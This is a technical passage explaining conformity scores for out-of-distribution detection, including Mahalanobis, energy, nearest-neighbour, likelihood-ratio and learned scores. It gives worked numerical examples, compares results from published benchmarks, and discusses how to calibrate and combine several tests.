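For example, let valid inputs consist of 100 independent standard normal numbers, and let OOD inputs differ only in that the first number has mean 3 instead of 0. The logarithm of p(x)/q(x) is 4.5 − 3x₁, so the best detector ignores the other 99 numbers and rejects inputs with a high x₁. The table compares it with scores that use less knowledge:

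| Conformity score | What the engineer must know | OOD inputs caught at α = 0.05 | Valid inputs rejected to catch 91% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio (−x₁) | which number changes, and that it rises | 91% | 5% |
| −\|x₁\| | which number changes | 85% | 10% |
| Minus the largest \|xᵢ\| | that only one number changes | 35% | 72% |
| Density of valid inputs | nothing about OOD inputs | 16% | 78% |

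The density score depends only on the sum of the 100 squares. For valid inputs this sum averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. The shift raises the average by only 9, so random variation in the 99 irrelevant numbers largely hides it. The detector uses the exact density, so it has no estimation error, but it would have to reject 78% of valid inputs to match the ratio's detection rate.

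The ratio score is only this good if the engineer is right about the shift. It catches 5% of OOD inputs whose second number has shifted, no more than a random score would, and almost none whose first number has fallen by 3. The density score catches 16% in every case. A rough guess can still help a lot. If the assumed direction of the shift is 45 degrees off, the ratio score catches 68%, and it beats the density score as long as the error is below about 77 degrees. But in 100 dimensions, a randomly chosen direction falls within that limit only about 2% of the time.

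Real detectors have neither p nor q, so the common families of scores approximate them in different ways, and each family fails when its approximation is wrong.

### Distances between features

Many detectors for images use a classifier's *features*, the numbers that its last hidden layer computes from an image. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far the features φ(x) are from the nearest class:

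d(x) = the smallest value, over all classes c, of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

Here μ_c is the average feature vector of class c, and the covariance matrix Σ describes how features vary within the classes. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to differences in directions where valid features vary a lot. The conformity score is −d(x). It ranks inputs by their density under the best-fitting class, assuming each class is normally distributed with the same covariance matrix. In the example with 100 numbers, this score gives the same ranking as the density score.

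*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) shows how these assumptions fail. In the SwinV2-B network, feature vector lengths varied much more than the fitted normal distributions predicted. Images with short feature vectors tended to get small distances whether they were valid or not, so the detector accepted many OOD images. Single-colour images can pass the detector this way because they produce weak responses in the network.

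Their remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the averages, the covariance matrix and the distances. At a threshold that rejects 5% of valid images, the detector then accepted 31.3% of NINCO's OOD images, down from 58.2%. The normalization also spread the false rejections over more of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, from 634 to 728. Rejecting 5% of images at random would affect about 920 classes, if each had 50 images.

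The *relative Mahalanobis distance*, which Ren and colleagues proposed, fits one more normal distribution to all classes together and subtracts the distance under that distribution from d(x). This makes the score a likelihood ratio, with the overall distribution of features as the alternative. Suppose the classes differ only in the first of 100 independent features. The other 99 contribute equally to both distances, so they cancel out and no longer add noise. However, the detector can then no longer detect OOD inputs that are unusual only in those 99 features.

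A *nearest-neighbour score* is minus the distance r from the input's features to those of the k-th nearest training example. It requires no assumption about the shape of the classes. The score ranks inputs in the same order as the simple density estimate k/(n v rᵈ), where n is the number of training examples, d the number of features and v the volume of a ball of radius 1. This method treats a given distance as equally unusual everywhere in feature space. Valid inputs from a sparse group have distant neighbours, so the detector rejects them first. It also has to store the training examples, which Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, consider infeasible for systems such as self-driving cars.

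### Energy

A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, called a *logit*, and the softmax turns these into probabilities. As Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, explain, the *energy* of an input with logits f₁, …, f_K is

E(x) = −log(exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)).

Using −E(x) as the conformity score assumes that a classifier produces larger logits, and therefore lower energy, for inputs like its training data.

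Energy depends on the overall level of the logits, which can't be recovered from the probabilities. The logits 10, 0, 0 and the logits 2, −8, −8 both give the first class a probability of 99.99%, but the energies are about −10 and −2. But ordinary training rewards only correct probabilities, and adding the same amount to every logit changes the energy without changing any probability, so training doesn't force unfamiliar inputs to have high energy.

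Karzanov and Detyniecki add this missing pressure by training with artificial outliers. To create them, they start from the average features of valid data and move in a direction in which those features vary little. They stop at a Mahalanobis distance between the 95th and 99th percentiles of the calibration examples' distances, so that the outliers are neither obvious nor indistinguishable from valid data. Training then pushes the energies of valid examples and artificial outliers apart. The method relies on real OOD inputs differing from valid data in similar directions. Because the calibration examples influence training, the rank argument no longer applies to them, so Karzanov and Detyniecki use a second calibration set to compute p-values.

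### Likelihood ratios and complexity corrections

An engineer can also compute a log-likelihood ratio with a deep generative model, by subtracting the log-likelihood under a background model from the log-likelihood under the main one. The background model should capture what valid and OOD images have in common, such as smooth areas, so that only the distinctive content affects the score. If it learns the distinctive content too, the ratio does little to separate valid images from OOD ones. If it assigns some OOD images a lower likelihood than the main model does, those images look valid.

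Serrà and colleagues (2020), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, use an ordinary image compressor as the background. A compressed file of L bits corresponds to a probability of 2⁻ᴸ, so the score

log₂ p(x) + L(x)

compares the model's probability for the image with the compressor's. Simple images have high likelihoods, but they also compress well, and the two effects partly cancel.

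Nalisnick and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model needed 3.464 bits per dimension for valid images and 2.389 for house numbers. If a compressor needed 4.8 and 3.2, subtracting the model's figures would give scores of 1.34 for valid images and 0.81 for house numbers, which is the right order. The correction cannot help when OOD images are as complex as valid ones, because it adds about the same amount to both scores.

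### Autoencoders and one-class networks

Cai and Koutsoukos wanted scores that a car could compute in real time. One of their scores measures how well a variational autoencoder reconstructs an image after compressing it into a short code. This score works only if a network trained on valid images reconstructs OOD images badly. Training does not ensure this, and a plain OOD image may be easy to reconstruct.

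The other score uses deep support vector data description (SVDD), which trains a network to map valid inputs as close as possible to a fixed centre. Inputs that land further from the centre count as more unusual. The network could train perfectly by mapping every input to the centre, but then all inputs would have the same score and the detector would accept everything. To prevent this, the designers leave out certain parts of the network, such as constant bias terms.

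Even with a good score, a car that reacts to every small p-value will often react to false alarms. At ten frames per second and α = 0.05, it would do so every two seconds on average. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore compute a factor εp^(ε−1) from the p-value p of each input and multiply the factors of successive inputs. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.05 gives a factor of 2.24 and a p-value of 0.5 gives 0.71. Ten p-values of 0.05 in a row give a product of 3,125, while ten of 0.5 give about 0.03. The detector therefore raises an alarm only after a run of unusual inputs. In simulations of an emergency braking system in heavy rain, it gave very few false alarms and reacted within a second.

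The theory behind this product requires independent p-values, but successive video frames resemble each other and all share one calibration set. The paper's formula for the p-value also leaves out the added 1, so a single valid frame that looks stranger than every calibration example would get a p-value of zero and make the product infinite.

### Equivariance errors

*iDECODe*, by Kaur, Jha and colleagues, instead measures how much a classifier's answer changes when an image is rotated or otherwise transformed. Classifiers are often trained to give the same answer after such a transformation. They learn this from valid images, so their answers may change more when the image is OOD. In its simplest form, the nonconformity score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities before and after a transformation.

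If rotation changes a two-class prediction from 95% and 5% to 90% and 10%, the error is 0.005. If rotation changes the prediction from 80% and 20% to 30% and 70%, the error is 0.5. Another version trains a network to guess which transformation an image has undergone, and uses the error of that guess. A single transformation is noisy evidence, so the method adds up the errors over several. It draws the transformations at random, independently for each calibration example and each new input, which keeps the scores exchangeable.

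The method fails when an OOD input gives equally vague predictions before and after the transformation. If the classifier assigns 10% to each of ten classes both times, the error is zero and the input looks valid. Kaur and colleagues suggest that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, one measure of the difference between the two predictions, could work badly for this reason, and it did relatively poorly in their experiments. Transformations that the network is designed to handle correctly are also useless, because the error is small for every input.

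### What comparisons of scores show

Novello and colleagues compared 18 scores on networks of the same type, ResNet-18. *Near-OOD* images resemble the valid ones, while *far-OOD* images differ more. Four of the scores had these AUROCs, in percent:

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, near | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 87.7 | 80.4 | 83.3 | 90.2 |
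| Energy | 86.9 | 80.8 | 82.6 | 91.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.7 | 80.3 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 86.7 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 74.9 |

If scores on near-OOD ImageNet-200 were normally distributed with equal spread, the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC of 62.5% would mean catching 12% of OOD images at α = 0.05, and an AUROC of 81.8% would mean catching 36%. Catching 36% with the Mahalanobis distance would mean rejecting about 21% of valid images instead of 5%.

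*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports almost the same near-OOD result as earlier comparisons for the plain Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet-200, 61.9%. Subtracting the overall distance, as the relative version does, raises this to 82.6%, slightly above the 81.6% for nearest neighbours.

Müller and Hein tested scores on 44 networks trained to classify ImageNet, many of them newer and larger than ResNet-18. They set each threshold to reject 5% of valid images and averaged the results over five OOD collections:

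| Score | OOD images accepted, average over 44 networks |
|---|---|
| Energy | 53.0% |
| Highest class probability | 52.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 42.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 41.8% |
| Relative, with normalized features | 38.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance, with normalized features | 34.9% |

On average, the Mahalanobis distance now does better than nearest neighbours even without normalization, but results vary widely between networks. On a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive method, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space, the plain Mahalanobis distance accepted 95.5% of OOD images and the normalized one 44.5%. The best score for that network was ASH, which alters the network's internal activations before computing a score. It accepted 40.6% of OOD images on that network, but 90.7% on average across networks.

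The comparison of bounding-box scores showed a similar reversal on near-OOD images for ImageNet. Switching from a ResNet to the transformer ViT-B/16 raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 55.4% to 79.0% and lowered that of ASH from 78.2% to 53.2%. With another transformer, Swin-T, ASH did worse than random scoring, averaging 45.4% in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). An engineer therefore cannot take the best score from a published table without testing it on the network they plan to use.

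Better scores and networks have not solved the hardest cases. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. Earlier annotators had given them wrong labels, such as "electric ray" for a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish. These OOD images went through the same selection as the valid ones, so a detector cannot recognize them by differences in how the photographs were collected.

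They tried 21 scores on each of eight networks, again rejecting 5% of valid images. Some version of the Mahalanobis distance was best on six of the eight. Even the best combination, the normalized relative Mahalanobis distance on the DINOv3-7B network, accepted 64.4% of the OOD images. On EVA02-L, the best score accepted 65.0% of these images but only 16.9% of NINCO's.

The results for EVA02-L also show that AUROC can mislead someone who has chosen α = 0.05. The normalized Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 83.8%, compared with 68.9% for energy. But at the threshold that rejects 5% of valid images, the Mahalanobis distance accepted 65.0% of the OOD images and energy accepted 67.2%. Most of the Mahalanobis distance's advantage is at thresholds that reject many more valid images.

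### Naming the alternatives

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested scores that use a guess about OOD images. Their networks were vision-language models, which measure how well an image matches a piece of text. The detector compares each image with the names of the 1,000 valid classes and with a list of other names. The score, from an earlier method called NegLabel, is

(total match with valid names) / (total match with valid names + total match with other names).

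This ranks images by the ratio of the two totals, so it resembles the Neyman–Pearson score, with the list of other names in the role of q. The averages over eight models show how much the list matters. The figures are the shares of OOD images accepted when the detector rejects 5% of valid ones:

| Other names | Fi-ImageNet-1k | Photographs of plants |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary words unlike the valid classes | 74.6% | 1.2% |
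| Close relatives of each valid class, suggested by a language model | 58.6% | 40.4% |
| Both lists | 58.8% | 5.2% |
| The correct names of the OOD images | 13.8% | no figure |

Without any other names, the best score for each model accepted 77.8% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images on average. Adding words unlike the valid classes works very well for plants, but hardly helps with images that look like the valid classes. Using both lists is a good compromise for these two collections. The correct names would reduce acceptance to 13.8%, but no user would have them in advance. The models can therefore distinguish most of these images, and the main obstacle is not knowing which names to compare them with.

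### Learning the score from unlabelled test data

A batch of new inputs may contain information about OOD inputs even if nobody has labelled it. Suppose a share π of the batch is OOD, so its density is (1 − π)p(x) + πq(x). Train a classifier to distinguish known valid examples from the batch. With enough data, it learns to rank inputs by the ratio

p(x) / [(1 − π)p(x) + πq(x)],

which rises whenever p(x)/q(x) rises. The classifier therefore learns the best ranking without anyone knowing π or q.

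BCOPS, which Guan and Tibshirani describe in *Prediction and Outlier Detection in Classification Problems* (2022), applies this idea to each class separately. It splits both the labelled data and the test batch in half, trains a scoring function on one half of each, and uses it to compare the test inputs with the labelled examples in the other half. It then swaps the halves and repeats. The split keeps the scoring function independent of the examples it ranks. An input that fits no class gets an empty label set.

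AdaDetect, by Marandon, Lei and colleagues (*Adaptive Novelty Detection with False Discovery Rate Guarantee*, 2024), needs no class labels. It sets aside some valid examples for training, then mixes the calibration examples with the test inputs. A classifier learns to distinguish the training examples from this mixture. Because it treats calibration examples and valid test inputs alike, their scores remain exchangeable even though the classifier was trained on all of them. AdaDetect can learn from every test input, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate.

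Both methods need enough OOD inputs in the batch. In the example with 100 numbers, suppose an engineer has 10,000 valid examples and an unlabelled batch of 10,000. The engineer takes the difference between their average values as the direction of the shift and uses it to score new inputs. At α = 0.05, the detector catches:

| OOD share of the batch | OOD inputs caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 16% |
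| 2% | about 32% |
| 5% | about 71% |
| 10% | about 86% |

With 1% OOD inputs, the learned direction is so noisy that the detector does no better than one that uses the plain density. Even this case is favourable, because the engineer knows that OOD inputs differ in their average. A flexible classifier would also have to learn how they differ. AdaDetect reduces the OOD share further by mixing calibration examples into the batch. If a batch of 1,000 inputs contains 50 that are OOD, adding 1,000 calibration examples halves their share from 5% to 2.5%.

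A learned score is also more sensitive to harmless changes in valid inputs. Suppose a new sensor raises the first number of every valid input by 3, and the user still wants to accept these inputs. The guarantee no longer holds for either score after this change. A density score calibrated before the change rejects 16% of the changed inputs, while a score that has learned to recognize the change rejects up to 91%.

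### Learning from known outliers

Some engineers have a collection of labelled OOD inputs, such as past cases of fraud. Liang, Sesia and Sun (2022), in *Integrative Conformal p-values for Powerful Out-of-Distribution Testing with Labeled Outliers*, combine it with valid data in three steps:

1. Compute a p-value p₀ for how usual the input is among valid examples.
2. Compute a second p-value p₁ for how usual it is among the known outliers.
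3. Divide p₀ by p₁, then rank this ratio among the ratios of valid calibration examples to get the final p-value.

Two inputs may both have p₀ = 0.04. If one has p₁ = 0.50, its ratio p₀/p₁ is 0.08, and the input is suspicious because it looks like a known outlier. If the other has p₁ = 0.02, its ratio is 2, because it looks even less like the known outliers than like the valid examples. The ratio is not a valid p-value, so the last step is essential, and it must treat the new input and the calibration examples symmetrically.

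The limit on false rejections holds even if the known outliers are unlike future ones, because the proof concerns only valid inputs. The detection rate has no similar guarantee. An entirely new kind of OOD input resembles neither collection, as in the case with a ratio of 2, and the detector may accept it even though a test using the ordinary p-value would have rejected it. The method also helps little if there are only a few known outliers. A user who expects both familiar and new kinds of OOD input may prefer to run this test alongside an ordinary one.

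### Combining several scores

Running several tests can raise the chance of a false rejection. If a detector rejects an input whenever any of three tests rejects it at the 5% level, it can reject up to 15% of valid inputs. The rate reaches 15% if the tests never reject the same valid input, but is 14.3% if they are independent and 5% if they always agree.

*Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (Ali, 2026) combines three such tests to check the changes that a program suggests to people who have received an unfavourable decision, for example about credit. Ali notes that the three separate guarantees do not provide a joint guarantee. In a census dataset, the tests flagged 7.1%, 4.4% and 6.4% of real records of people with favourable outcomes. Requiring a record to pass all three would therefore reject between 7.1% and 17.9% of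 these records, depending on how much the rejections overlap.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, runs each of the three tests at α/3. The total false rejection rate then cannot exceed α, however the tests depend on one another. At α = 0.05, each test runs at 1.67%, which requires at least 59 calibration examples. Twice the average of the p-values is also a valid combined p-value. It suits cases where all the scores are mildly suspicious, but one very small p-value among large ones has little effect on it.

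A more precise approach is to combine the scores first and calibrate only the result. For example, an engineer could use 1,000 valid examples to turn each of three scores into a p-value. The smallest p-value then becomes the new conformity score, which the engineer calibrates on another 1,000 examples. The usual rank argument applies to this combined score, so the limit is 5% for any number of tests. Bomatter and colleagues calibrate their two tests of the noise vector together for this reason.

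To see what each method costs, suppose that OOD inputs in the example with 100 numbers have a shift of 3 in one of the first three numbers, each equally often. Three scores each look at one of these numbers:

| Rule | Valid inputs rejected | OOD inputs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Use only one score, at 5% | 5% | 34% |
| Reject if any of three tests rejects at 5% | 14.3% | 92% |
| Reject if any of three tests rejects at 1.67% | 4.9% | 81% |
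| Calibrate the smallest p-value at 5% | 5% | 82% |

A single score catches 91% of the OOD inputs it is designed to detect but only 5% of other OOD inputs. Adding two more scores more than doubles the detection rate without increasing false rejections, as long as the engineer corrects for the number of tests.

Here the Bonferroni correction does almost as well as calibrating the combined score because the three scores are independent, but scores computed from the same network are often positively correlated. If all three scores were identical, the correction would reject only 1.67% of valid inputs and catch 81% of the OOD inputs that the score is designed to detect. Calibrating the combined score would reject the full 5% allowed and catch 91%.

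An engineer may instead try many scores on labelled OOD examples and keep the best one. The limit on false rejections still holds if the engineer does not use the calibration examples to choose the score. But the detection rate measured during the search is likely to be too high, because the chosen score may have done best partly by chance. To estimate the rate fairly, the engineer needs OOD examples that were not used in the search.
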